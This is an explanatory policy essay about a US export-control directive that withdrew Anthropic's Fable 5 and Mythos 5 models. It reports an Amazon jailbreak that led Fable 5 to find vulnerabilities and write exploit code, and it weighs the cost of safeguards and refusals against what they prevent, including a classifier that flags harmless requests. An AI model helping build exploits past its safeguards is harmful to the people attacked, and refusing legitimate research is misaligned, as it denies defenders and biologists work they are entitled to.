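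Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) states that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit code.

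If that is right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what people could already do, and the directive removed two models while the ability that prompted it remained available. The government may still have worried that a technique that worked on a minor task would lead to one that worked on a major one. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks.

The legal basis was unusual too. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. US law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a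 model counts as a release, because the user gets answers but never sees the weights or source code. Commerce could reply that someone might copy a model's abilities through distillation. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the deemed-export rules do not cover finished programs.

Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Some answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop a controlled item. That would justify controlling particular answers more readily than banning all foreign use. A ban would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

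By naming the two models, the directive avoided an old difficulty of export control, which is defining the dangerous capability in technical terms. It still faced the other two difficulties that Evans describes, knowing whom to keep an item from and being able to keep it from them. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so the order also cut off Americans. Rozenshtein points out that it could even have kept out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

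On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The letter, which Tech Policy Press quotes, also exempted their foreign employees from the licence requirement. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

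Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft scale rates how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort an attack would still need and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would have let both sides assess the technique by the same criteria, though it would not have settled whose account was right.

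### What refusals cost and what they prevent

How much the restriction harms medicine depends on how much better the restricted model is than the one biologists can use. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80 per cent of the time. The company's protein designers worked about ten times as fast on some parts of drug design with Mythos 5. These are the company's own results, and faster design does not shorten clinical trials. Even so, biologists are losing a useful tool, and the fallback to Opus makes up for only part of the loss.

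The harm that blocking prevents is harder to estimate because nobody knows what the blocked users would have done. The bird flu researcher got less help than a stronger model would have given. The chikungunya researchers could turn to another company's model, so Claude's refusals may have hindered them little.

In the AI scenario of Righetti's model of bioterrorism, expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year. If safeguards prevented a tenth of that increase, they would save 1,200 lives a year on average. Suppose, for illustration, that each year's new treatments save 10,000 lives a year and that the same safeguards delay them by a month. The delay would lead to about 830 deaths, fewer than the safeguards would prevent. A delay of seven weeks would reverse the result, and both the deaths prevented and the length of the delay are guesses. Still, the comparison suggests that vetting should be quick,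 since longer waits for legitimate researchers would mean more deaths from delayed treatments.

Refusing to help cybersecurity defenders can help attackers by leaving flaws open for longer. The Executive Brief's *Trump export control order forced Anthropic to disband Mythos derivative Fable 5* reports that Katie Moussouris and other security experts called the June directive harmful to defenders. Their argument is stronger for finding and repairing flaws, which less capable models can also do, than for developing complete exploits against well-protected systems. Anthropic roughly follows this distinction by letting the public use Fable 5.1 to find flaws but not to exploit them, although defenders sometimes need working exploits too.

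People who want narrower access in biology worry most about states. Weber wants to limit models this capable to trusted researchers and deny them to scientists from Russia, China and North Korea, which he says are developing prohibited weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 per cent of whom thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They worried most about AI helping less skilled people and states. Broad classifiers and basic vetting work better against that threat than against a state's best scientists. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wants assurance that the most powerful American models are reviewed for national security risks.

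Anthropic wants wider access for professionals but also considers trusted programmes the only safe way to offer frontier biology capabilities. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided Congress sets out a transparent process, which the June directive lacked. The company and its stricter critics therefore agree on vetting professional biologists and disagree mainly about whom to admit and who should decide. A programme limited to American organisations is easier to check and keeps the model from most of the scientists Weber fears, but it also excludes vaccine laboratories in the countries where a new disease may first appear.
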